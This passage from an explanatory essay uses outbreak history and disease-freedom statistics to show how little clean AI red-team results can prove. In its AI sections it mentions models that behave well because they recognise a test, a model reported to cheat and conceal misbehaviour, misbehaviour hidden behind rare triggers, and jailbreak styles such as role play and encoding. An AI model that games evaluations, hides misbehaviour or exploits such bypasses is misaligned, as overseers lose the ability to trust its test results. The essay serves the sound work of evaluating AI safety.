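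WHO's revised figure corrected for the delay but was still too high for the outbreak as a whole. Of 8,098 people with SARS worldwide, 774 died, which is 9.6%. The survival estimates came from Singapore and Hong Kong, which had good records, but about two-thirds of all cases were in mainland China. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a case fatality ratio of 7% there and 17% in Canada. Ghani and colleagues think that much of the variation between countries came from differences in how doctors defined a case and assigned a cause of death.

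### A harm that nobody was looking for

More time and more patients do not help if researchers are recording the wrong outcome. Before 2015, doctors regarded Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, as a cause of mild fever and rash. In 2007 it infected about three-quarters of the people on Yap, an island group in Micronesia, and investigators found no deaths or hospital admissions. In late 2015, after the virus reached Brazil, doctors there noticed an unusual number of babies born with microcephaly, an abnormally small head that usually reflects poor brain development. WHO declared an international emergency in February 2016, and in April the CDC concluded that Zika was the cause.

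The earlier assessment was broadly right about the people who caught the virus. The most serious harm was to their babies, and it became apparent only months later. Yap's population was also too small to reveal this harm. Researchers later estimated that infection in the first three months of pregnancy carried about a 1% risk of microcephaly. If 50 women on the islands had been infected at that stage, the expected number of affected babies would have been 0.5, so even investigators watching for birth defects might have seen none.

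Zika spread in French Polynesia in 2013 and 2014, and the population was large enough for its effect on pregnancies to be detectable. But researchers found the cluster of affected pregnancies there only when they went back to the records after the alarm in Brazil. The earlier finding of "no severe illness reported" covered only fever, hospital admission and death, so observing more adult patients would not have revealed the risk of birth defects.

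### Findings passed on without checking

On 14 January 2020, WHO wrote on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of the new coronavirus in Wuhan. WHO's Maria Van Kerkhove told reporters the same day that limited spread between people was possible, particularly within families. On 20 January, Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese respiratory specialist leading an official expert team, confirmed that the virus was passing between people and had infected health workers. Researchers who later studied the first 425 confirmed patients in Wuhan concluded that the virus had been spreading between close contacts since the middle of December.

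WHO correctly named the source of the finding in its message. But its staff did not visit Wuhan until 20 January, so they had not checked the finding there. Someone who heard the reassurance from both the Chinese authorities and WHO might have thought that both had investigated, when there had been only one investigation. WHO also left out Van Kerkhove's warning, from which readers would have learned that the question was still open.

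### When the first patients are the sickest

Early figures can also make a disease look deadlier than it is. The first people tested are often those ill enough to go to hospital, while people with mild illness stay at home uncounted. By 21 January 2020, four patients in Wuhan had died and 25 had recovered. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* (2020) used these figures to estimate the risk of death at 14% (interval 3.9% to 32%). Leaving out patients who were still ill avoided one error, but the estimate applied only to people in hospital. Readers who took it as the risk for everyone infected would have greatly overestimated the danger.

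The same problem arose at the start of the 2009 influenza pandemic. Early reports from Mexico, where many of the first known patients had severe pneumonia, suggested a dangerous virus, while other countries thought it was mild. Nishiura and colleagues tried to reconcile these impressions by correcting the North American figures for delay. By 1 May, two of 399 confirmed patients in the United States had died (0.5%), and the correction raised this rate to 1.23% (interval 0.21% to 3.76%). By 10 June, four of 2,978 confirmed patients in Canada had died, and the corrected rate was 0.18% (0.05% to 0.41%).

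The American estimate was almost seven times the Canadian one for the same virus. Nishiura and colleagues thought the American figure was probably too high. Laboratories may have missed many mild cases in the first weeks, and with only two deaths, chance could account for much of the gap. Later estimates that tried to include everyone with symptoms put the risk of death below one in a thousand. Missing mild cases had raised the American ratio and the delay before deaths occurred had lowered it, so correcting only for the delay moved the estimate further from the truth.

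The absence of deaths in the first days was equally poor evidence that the virus was mild. On 21 April there were 42 American cases and no deaths. Nishiura and colleagues calculated that this was compatible with a case fatality ratio of up to 21.2%, because so few of the patients had been ill long enough to die. Their assumptions imply that the 42 cases provided only as much information as about 13 cases with known outcomes. Canada had 91 cases and no deaths on 24 April, but case numbers were growing faster there, so more of the cases were recent and they provided only as much information as about 16 with known outcomes. The upper limit for Canada was therefore 16.8%, only slightly lower than the American one.

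### Two reports on Omicron in six days

In December 2021 the Omicron variant was replacing Delta in England, and its share of cases was doubling about every two days. On 16 December, Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2021) reported in *Growth, population distribution and immune escape of Omicron in England* that they had found "no evidence" that Omicron differed from Delta in severity, but that data on hospital visits were "still very limited".

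Ferguson and colleagues wrote in their summary that the results suggested "at most limited changes in severity" between Omicron and Delta. That was reasonable for symptoms but too strong for hospital visits. People with Omicron were about as likely as people with Delta to have no symptoms, with an odds ratio of 0.98 and a narrow interval of 0.95 to 1.02. But there had been only 24 hospital visits among the 15,087 people with probable Omicron. The odds ratio for a visit was 0.95, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.47, so the odds could have been 39% lower with Omicron or 47% higher.

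News coverage made the result sound clearer than it was. Washington Examiner's *UK study finds 'no evidence' of omicron having lower severity than delta* quoted the researchers as finding no evidence of "lower" severity, but the report's word was "different". The headline of Head and Van Elsland's *Modeling suggests rapid spread of omicron in England* (2021) ended with "but same severity as delta". People hoping for a milder variant would have taken either version as bad news, although the data could not rule out a large reduction in severity.

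Six days later, the Imperial team did report a reduction. *Hospitalisation risk for Omicron cases in England* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) included 200 hospital visits among people with Omicron, more than eight times as many as the first report. In the main analysis, the risk of any visit was 25% lower than with Delta, and the risk of staying at least one night was 41% lower. The two results are compatible, because the new ratio for any visit, 0.75, lies inside the interval from the first report.

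Daily figures in the second report also show how much a simple comparison would have exaggerated the reduction. Among people tested in the community from 1 to 14 December, 0.36% of Omicron cases and 1.17% of Delta cases had visited hospital. Comparing these rates directly would make Omicron look 69% less likely to lead to a hospital visit. But half of the Omicron cases had tested positive in the last two days of the fortnight, compared with 12% of the Delta cases, so people with Omicron had had less time to become seriously ill.

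Delta alone shows how strong this effect was. Of the people who tested positive for it on 1 December, 1.9% had a recorded hospital visit by the time of the analysis, compared with 0.4% of those who tested positive on 14 December. The later group had had less time to go to hospital, and hospital records were slow to arrive. Nothing suggests that Delta itself had become milder. Omicron patients also tended to be younger. Ferguson and colleagues compared people of the same age group, sex, ethnicity, region, vaccination status and test date, which reduced the apparent difference between Omicron and Delta from 69% to 25%.

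Past infections explained part of the remaining reduction in hospitalisation. Of the Omicron cases, 13.1% were known reinfections, compared with 2.5% of the Delta cases, and previously infected people were less likely to need hospital care. Many earlier infections had never been detected. Imperial College London's *Some reduction in hospitalisation for Omicron v Delta in England* explains that more than half of England's population may have had the virus before Omicron arrived. When the team assumed that testing had caught only a third of past infections, the reduction fell from 25% to 11% for any hospital visit and from 41% to 28% for overnight stays. On that assumption, the difference came from patients' immunity, and a population with fewer past infections would have had less of it.

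The published intervals look too narrow for so few patients. Ferguson and colleagues give 0.70 to 0.81 for any hospital visit, but with 200 visits among Omicron cases, the interval would normally be at least as wide as about 0.65 to 0.87, by the same calculation as for Alpha's deaths. An interval of that relative width around the corrected ratio of 0.89 would include 1, which means no difference. The reduction in overnight stays is better supported. Although it rests on at most 53 Omicron patients, a suitably wide interval around the corrected ratio of 0.72 stays just below 1.

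Ferguson and colleagues also warned that the reduction had to be weighed against a greater risk of catching Omicron, because vaccines and past infection protected less well against infection than before.

### How often do reassurances fail?

SARS, Zika and Omicron show how first assessments go wrong, but we cannot use them to estimate how often, because they are famous partly for those mistakes. Suppose officials issue 100 reassurances and five prove false. If people remember four of the five false ones but only one in twenty of the other 95, they will recall about nine, nearly half of them false, although the true rate is 5%.

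A fair estimate of how often first assessments go wrong must also include the forgotten cases. WHO's evaluations of later COVID-19 variants are useful here because the agency issues them whether or not the variant goes on to cause trouble. The evaluations of five variants give a partial count.

| Variant | First finding on severity | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EG.5 | August 2023: no reports of greater severity | Intensive-care and hospital-death figures stayed stable |
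| JN.1 | Winter 2023–24: no evidence of greater severity | Early US hospital records and later WHO reviews suggested no increase |
| NB.1.8.1 | May 2025: no sign of more severe illness | WHO found no increase among JN.1's descendants at the end of 2025 |
| XFG | June 2025: no sign of more severe illness or deaths | WHO found no increase among JN.1's descendants at the end of 2025 |
| BA.3.2 | December 2025: no data indicating greater severity | Unsettled |

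The XFG finding comes from *WHO TAG-VE Risk Assessment On COVID VUM (Variant Under Monitoring) XFG*, a repost of WHO's evaluation. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, quotes WHO's finding on BA.3.2. BA.3.2 does not descend from JN.1, so the conclusion about JN.1's descendants does not apply to it. WHO still rated the overall risk from COVID-19 as moderate on 30 July 2026, but that rating covers all variants together and does not compare BA.3.2 with the others.

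The first four reassurances therefore appear to have held up. That is encouraging, but four cases alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 50%. All four variants also descended from Omicron and spread among people with a lot of immunity, so whatever kept one of them from being more severe may have protected people from the others too.

A reassurance can also stand only because nobody was able to test it. Mass testing helped researchers overturn the reassurance about Alpha, but by the end of 2024 WHO was describing a "substantial reduction" in testing and data reporting. If EG.5 or XFG had raised the risk of death by 20% or 30%, the remaining surveillance might well have missed it.

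WHO cited stable figures for intensive care and hospital deaths at the end of 2025, so a large increase in severity is unlikely. But severity can increase without raising the death rate among hospital patients, as happened with Alpha. Admissions to intensive care are more informative, though they also depend on how many people are infected and how completely hospitals report.

A fuller count could start from WHO's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) variant data*, which lists the variants the agency has designated for attention. For each one, researchers would record the first statement on severity and the best later comparison with other variants. They would then need to separate reassurances that a large study had confirmed from those nobody had tested, because counting both as successes would make the failure rate look lower than the evidence justifies.

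Even a good count of this kind would apply mainly to new variants of a familiar virus. It would be much less informative about a new disease such as SARS, or about a variant like Alpha, which spread before most people had been vaccinated or infected.

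## How much can a clean result rule out?

A clean result is evidence against danger only to the extent that a dangerous variant or model would probably have failed the test. PHE's first comparison of deaths had about a one in four chance of detecting the increase PHE later found for Alpha, so its null result was only weak evidence that Alpha was no deadlier. If an AI model gives no harmful answers to a set of 520 harmful requests, that can be good evidence that it answers fewer than 1 in 100 such requests harmfully, but it is almost no evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

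### Why a null result is evidence at all

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the earlier odds of danger by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the pathogen or model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not.

Suppose a harmless variant would always pass a study and a dangerous one would pass three times in ten. The likelihood ratio of a pass, dangerous to harmless, is then 0.3. If the odds of danger were even before the study, a pass lowers them to 0.3 to 1, and the probability of danger falls from 50% to 23%. If a dangerous variant would pass nine times in ten, the probability falls only to 47%. If nobody has run a study, the absence of bad findings is equally likely for a dangerous variant and a harmless one, so the ratio is 1 and the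 probability stays at 50%.

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is, taken literally, wrong whenever someone has searched with some chance of success. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued this with an example about fossils, which Strevens (2008) retells in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to him. An expedition tests whether two living species share an ancestor by digging for the remains of a creature intermediate between them. It is more likely to find such remains if the species share an ancestor, so it is more likely to find nothing if they do not. Finding nothing therefore counts against a shared ancestor, at least slightly. Sober concluded that the saying really means that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

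The argument applies only if the team completed the dig as planned. If their truck broke down on the way, the lack of fossils is no evidence about ancestry. Similarly, a lack of reports of severe illness means little if the region has stopped reporting.

Strevens accepts Sober's arithmetic but thinks the saying expresses a different worry, that nobody can agree how weak the evidence is. If the intermediate creature existed, the chance of digging it up depends on where it lived, how often its remains fossilized and whether any fossils lie where the expedition dug. Scientists can reasonably disagree about all of this. They will agree that finding nothing counts against the creature but not by how much, so they cannot tell whether it never existed or they should have dug longer. Finding a fossil causes no such dispute, because there could be no fossil without the creature. Strevens admits that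 this view may go too far, since it implies that no search counts as scientific evidence of absence unless it covers everywhere the thing could be.

In a study of patients, researchers can usually calculate the chance of missing an increase in danger of a given size, at least as far as that chance depends on the number of deaths. With an AI model, people may disagree widely about whether the testers would have brought out an ability the model had. A positive control, a case known to have the property, narrows that disagreement because testers can count how often they detect the property.

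### The formula used for cattle diseases

Animal-health authorities face this problem routinely, because a country that claims to be free of a disease may have to justify the claim with tests that found nothing. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* sets out the usual method, and *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* calls that method the current reference for estimating the probability of freedom from infection.

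The core of the calculation is short. Call the probability of danger beforehand the prior, and the probability that the test detects a real danger its sensitivity. For a comparison of two variants, the sensitivity is the study's power. If there are no false positives, all the safe cases pass, and they make up a share of 1 − prior. Dangerous cases that slip through make up prior × (1 − sensitivity). The safe share of everything that passes is:

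probability of safety after a negative = (1 − prior) / (1 − prior × sensitivity)

The table shows the result for three levels of sensitivity. The lowest, 24%, is roughly the chance that PHE's first comparison would have detected a 65% increase in deaths.

| Probability of danger beforehand | Safe after a negative, sensitivity 24% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
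| 50% | 57% | 83% | 95% |
| 90% | 13% | 36% | 69% |

If the probability that Alpha was no deadlier started at 50%, PHE's null result raised it to 57%. That figure is slightly too high, because the formula treats all non-significant results alike, and PHE's study found slightly more deaths among the people with Alpha. A calculation from the actual deaths gives about 54%.

The starting probability (the rows) matters as much as the test's sensitivity (the columns). Someone who thinks that new descendants of Omicron are rarely more severe might start with a 10% chance that the latest one is, and even a weak study that found no increase would leave them 92% confident that it isn't. But they were already 90% confident before the study. Developers build new AI models to be more capable than the last ones, so a reader might reasonably start with a 90% chance that a new model is better at some dangerous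 task. After a clean result from a test with 95% sensitivity, the chance would still be 31%.

Leaving out false positives is reasonable for cattle because vets retest any herd that gives a positive sample. For a significance test with a 5% false-positive rate, including them lowers the figure from 57% to 56%. The change would be larger for a test with a high false-positive rate, because a harmless thing would be less likely to pass.

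How much a clean result can rule out depends on the danger in question. Foddai, Stockmarr and Boklund (2016), in *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, studied a Danish programme that tests the pooled milk of about 4,100 dairy herds every three months for antibodies to a cattle virus. If one permanently infected calf had entered one herd 90 days earlier, the programme would have had a 12.1% chance of detecting it. Starting from roughly even odds that the herds were free of the virus, a clean round of tests gave only 51.6% confidence that no herd had it. A more sensitive laboratory test raised the chance of detection to 43.7% and the confidence to 62.4%.

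With the original test, the programme had a 64.5% chance of detecting the virus if infected calves had entered eight herds. A clean round therefore gave 72.5% confidence that fewer than eight were infected. The same milk samples provided better evidence against a small outbreak than against a single infected herd. All the figures were higher a year after the virus arrived than after 90 days, because antibodies take time to spread through a herd.

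The number of tests can be a misleading guide to how much they prove. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, estimated the probability that Sweden was free of a dangerous fox tapeworm. They assumed a 50% probability in 2000 and reached 99% by the end of 2009. The Swedish data included about 88,000 pigs and just under 3,000 foxes. Given their assumptions about how common the parasite would be and how often inspectors would recognise it, ten years of pig inspections had only about a one-in-fifteen chance of finding it. The foxes should have yielded more than 20 positive tests if the parasite was present, so their negative results were far more informative.

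The 99% also depended on assuming that the parasite, if present, would infect 1% of foxes. Wahlström and colleagues found that such choices strongly influenced the result. If a newly arrived parasite had infected only one fox in 1,000, probably none of the 305 foxes tested in 2009 would have had it. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, a 2024 assessment of the sheep disease scrapie, states that absolute proof of freedom from disease is impossible. Confidence depends on how many animals vets test, how accurate the test is and how common they assume the disease would be.

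### Zero events in many trials

AI testers often ask how frequently a model does something harmful. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful output in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. A surgeon with no complications in 60 operations can claim only that the rate is probably below 5%.

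*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57% by the exact formula (3/n gives 0.58%), or about one in 174.

That limit is useful, but it still allows a lot of harm. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass the test 59% of the time. If users then sent it a million similar requests, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers. Testers would need 2,995 prompts to bring its chance of passing below 5%.

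People can also misuse the upper limit by treating it as the likely rate. Suppose an old model has given 200 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts, and a new model has given none to 100. The upper limits are about 2.2% and 3%, so a cautious manager might keep the old model. But the new model's limit is higher only because it has had fewer tests, and its rate may well be lower than the old model's 2%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in later decisions can backfire, and recommend a full Bayesian calculation that includes existing knowledge.

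A Bayesian calculation needs a starting assumption, and with data this sparse, the choice affects the result. Two standard ways of representing ignorance about a rate give upper limits of 0.57% and 0.37% after the same 520 clean answers. A developer who reports a Bayesian limit should therefore state the starting assumption.

### When the trials are related

The rule of three treats every prompt as an independent trial, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information. Patients infected in the same outbreak can also be alike, so each additional patient can add less information too.

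Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 520 by 3.4 gives the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. If the correlation were 1, each family would count as a single prompt, and the set would be equivalent to about 21.

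Using 153 in the earlier formulas raises the upper limit from 0.57% to about 1.9%. It also raises, from 59% to 86%, the chance that an AI model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 will pass. Kaur calls this substitution a first approximation and recommends the beta-binomial, a statistical model in which the harm rate varies between families. With the same family size and correlation, the beta-binomial gives an upper limit of about 1.2% and a 77% chance that the same AI model will pass. Both methods give a limit at least twice the original 0.57%.

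Testers may also count answers when they should count prompts, or the reverse. Kaur's example is the report Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic used 328 prompts and found four on which the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such an answer. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users.

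### Common harms and rare harms

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, published the preprint in July 2026 partly to oppose the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur's central idea is the "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can change the odds of danger under a fixed testing budget.

The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model produces harmful answers at some rate p, or it does so at half that rate, which Kaur describes as the improvement developers most often claim. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is then:

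[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and a rate of one in 100, the ratio is about 0.07, so a clean result would raise someone's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 93%. For a rate of one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and confidence would rise to 56%, about the same as after PHE's first comparison of deaths. For one in 10,000, it would rise to 51%.

Ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. The figures below assume that no prompt produces a harmful answer.

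| What a clean result would achieve | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Keep the chance of a false pass below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The change in the odds needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. Existing tests can be large enough to detect harms that occur about once in 100 requests. Kaur examined eight public test sets, ranging from 250 to 2,100 prompts, and seven had at least the 299 needed to keep false passes below 5%. None had the 2,995 needed for harms that occur once in 1,000 requests.

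Kaur then assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts for one kind of harm. On that assumption, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. But if a harm is that rare, Kaur argues, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence. The 100,000 limit is a judgment about budgets, and a laboratory that could run a million independent prompts would lower the threshold to about one in 720,000.

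Kaur concludes in the preprint that, for harms more common than about one in 750, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The two results need not conflict. If the rate were one in 100, testers would expect about five harmful answers, and at half that rate they would expect between two and three. Seeing only one would therefore suggest the lower rate, and seeing none would suggest it more strongly. For a harm as rare as one in 10,000, a single harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result hardly changes them.

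These calculations also concern how often a harm occurs, not whether the model can produce the dangerous output at all. One reproducible example would prove that it can, but clean answers can't rule it out, however many there are.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur imagines a team whose campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds of danger to a ninth, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would for a harm at one in 1,000. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to make a failure informative. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt based on earlier answers.

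Kaur's benchmark results assume that the trials are roughly independent, which is probably the weakest part of the argument. Attackers who learn as they go may find rare harms faster than the table suggests. Evaluation awareness could have the opposite effect. If a model behaves well throughout because it recognises the test, all 520 clean answers come from a single decision and may provide little more evidence than one. Kaur suspects this second problem is more likely but acknowledges there is no proof. The harm rates in the preprint are also assumptions, not measurements of current models.

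### Testing the claim that an ability is absent

To support a claim of absence, testers have to reverse the usual significance test, which starts by assuming no effect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a way to do this in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Testers first choose a safety threshold for how often the model succeeds at the dangerous task. They then assume that it succeeds at least that often, and claim absence only if the results make this assumption implausible.

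With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% error rate, the model must fail all 299 independent trials. If testers want to allow one success, they need 473 trials. Fifty trials would not be enough even if the model failed all of them, so a study can no longer pass just by being small.

A model whose true success rate is below the 1% threshold can still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success. To confirm that a model this close to the threshold is below it, testers need to run more trials and allow a few successes.

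To reduce the number of trials, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test, in which testers update the likelihood ratio after each trial and stop as soon as it is decisive in either direction. They calculate that when the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average, with the same protection against error.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several abilities at once. If a model were exactly at the threshold for 20 separate abilities, tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly clear at least one of them about 64% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the number of clean trials required for each ability from 299 to 597. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

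All of this concerns average rates over a population of tasks, and a model with a low average can still fail every time on particular requests. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that testers who see only a model's answers cannot in general guarantee its behaviour on every input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request has one exact combination of 20 features, each present or absent. There are just over a million combinations, so a tester who tries 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of finding the bad one. Ordinary users will rarely come across it either, but an attacker who learns it can trigger the misbehaviour every time.

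*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on what a system can do, because further training or better tools may later enable it to do more. This is compatible with Kaur's figures. The 0.57% limit is valid only for the tested model, on prompts like those in the test, with the methods the testers used, so it does not apply when someone more skilled uses the same model.

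Developers test one model after another, so a missed danger may come to light later. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how often testers miss a system that has crossed a danger threshold and how far AI advances before they notice. If each round of tests has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous ability, two dangerous models in a row will pass a quarter of the time. This assumes the rounds are independent, but testers who reuse a method that missed the ability once may miss it again for the same reason.

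### Showing that two things are equally dangerous

The claim that a new system is no more dangerous than the last one compares two systems, but an upper limit describes only one. Suppose an old and a new model both give no harmful answers to 520 prompts. Each has an upper limit of 0.57%, so the new model's rate of harmful answers is unlikely to exceed the old one's by more than 0.57 percentage points. But this result doesn't limit the ratio between the two rates. The new model's true rate could be 0.5% and the old one's 0.01%, in which case the new model would give harmful answers 50 times as often.

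Comparisons usually need much more data. By Kaur's calculation, testers need 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. That is about 12 times the 299 needed to rule out a rate of 1% in a single model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that fall is 22.6%.

Suppose the old model gives five harmful answers to 520 prompts and the new one gives ten. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.19), but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new model's rate to the old one's runs from about 0.7 to 5.8, so the new model may be much less safe.

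Equivalence testing is the formal way to check a difference against a margin. Researchers choose the margin before they see the data, then look for evidence against the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. In the full version, they test both "higher by the margin or more" and "lower by the margin or more", and claim equivalence only if they can reject both. A claim of "no more dangerous" needs only the first test, called a non-inferiority test, so only the upper end of the confidence interval has to lie inside the margin.

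Suppose officials had been willing to call Alpha "no deadlier" if it raised the risk of death by less than 20%. Even if Alpha had been no deadlier, PHE would have needed nearly 60,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing it, at the death rate in its first comparison. It had about 1,350 in each. The interval from that comparison included a risk of death up to 2.8 times as high, so it could not rule out even a doubling.

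The two kinds of test can give results that look contradictory. Suppose doctors compare 200,000 people who have an old variant with 200,000 who have a new one, and 4.0% of the first group and 4.2% of the second go into hospital. The difference is statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.32 percentage points. The new variant is therefore slightly more severe, but if the agreed margin is one percentage point, it still counts as "no more dangerous". Whether that is acceptable depends on the margin, which should be based on how much extra harm people would tolerate. If researchers choose the margin after seeing the results, they can make almost any difference pass.

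An equivalence test prevents a small study from passing as proof of safety, but it does not help if the researchers measured something the danger would not change. A very large study of only hospital patients might have found Alpha's death rate within a strict margin and missed the extra admissions. Likewise, two AI models may both score close to zero on a task because the testers gave neither the tools the task required. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around a difference of zero.

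## What did the tests leave out?

Tests of AI models leave out many of the harms, users and conditions that matter, sometimes because nobody has thought of them. A clean result is evidence about those cases only if there is reason to think the model would behave the same way in them, and running more prompts of the same kind does not provide that reason.

### Why a clean result may not apply in real use

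Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but complies with 30% of the same requests in another language. Testers who send it 520 harmful requests in English will get no harmful answers and can report an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of compliance. If 5% of the harmful requests from real users are in the other language, the model will comply with 1.5% of all harmful requests, more than twice the reported limit. Testing a million English prompts would make the reported limit far lower, but the real rate would still be 1.5%.

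Kaur makes the same argument in general terms. A model may be harmful only on a kind of input that testers almost never try and users send nearly all the time, so a clean result on its own puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. To get a limit, testers need an assumption that links the two sets of inputs. One possibility is to assume that no request is more than k times as common in use as in the test. It follows that:

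rate of harm in use ≤ k × rate of harm in the test

If k is 3, the limit rises from 0.57% to 1.7%. But if users send a kind of request that the testers left out completely, such as requests in the second language, no value of k is large enough and the tests provide no limit.

Kaur also measured how closely the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar public test set, resemble 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts were more similar to each other than to the real queries, scoring 0.18 versus 0.057 on a measure based on shared words and 0.19 versus 0.055 on one based on meaning. On two further measures, the two test sets differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so passing both is not a substitute for a test on ordinary use.

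This is less damaging than it sounds, because most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes, so a good set of harmful requests ought to look different from ordinary queries. The most important comparison for catastrophic misuse is with attackers' requests, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those. The 9,089 queries therefore don't show how well the benchmarks represent attackers. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

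### Harms, steps, users and tools

Testers can miss a harm that nobody thought to look for, as happened with Zika's effect on unborn babies. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggest that the same could happen with AI. A language model also trained on genetic data might find biological threats that human experts would miss, and nobody would have written a test for them.

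Testers may also leave out a known harm on purpose. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it focused on what the model could do rather than whether it would misbehave, because it thought limited ability did more than good behaviour to keep current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. METR still noticed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR's conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research therefore does not show that Sol behaves well.

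A harmful project usually has several steps, and a model may be good at some and poor at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found large differences of this kind in legitimate work. Working on their own, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The average for an equal mix of the three would be 46%, which would hide these differences.

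A model that can do four of a project's five steps will fail a test of the whole project, and the testers may record that it lacks the ability. But an attacker who can do the fifth step needs help only with the other four. Testing each skill separately can also understate the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with partial competence in several skills may learn the rest from material in the prompt.

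How much a missing step matters therefore depends on who is using the model. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably get more out of a model than amateur attackers can, but perhaps not more than a state with a large budget and its own specialists. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task. That advantage lasts only until attackers can do the same, for example because the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or somebody has stolen them. Expert attackers are less of a worry while they outperform the model at the task, unless it makes an attack much cheaper or lets them attack on a larger scale.

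Better tools can greatly raise a model's score. In a 2024 example that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw) in a benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

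The wording and language of a request also matter, because a model can learn to refuse particular phrasings without learning to avoid the harm. Kaur notes that published attacks have used the past tense, other languages, encoded text and role play to get around refusals. Kaur recommends that developers report how consistently a model refuses reworded versions of the same request, and how much more often new types of attack succeed than known ones.

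### When the tasks are too short

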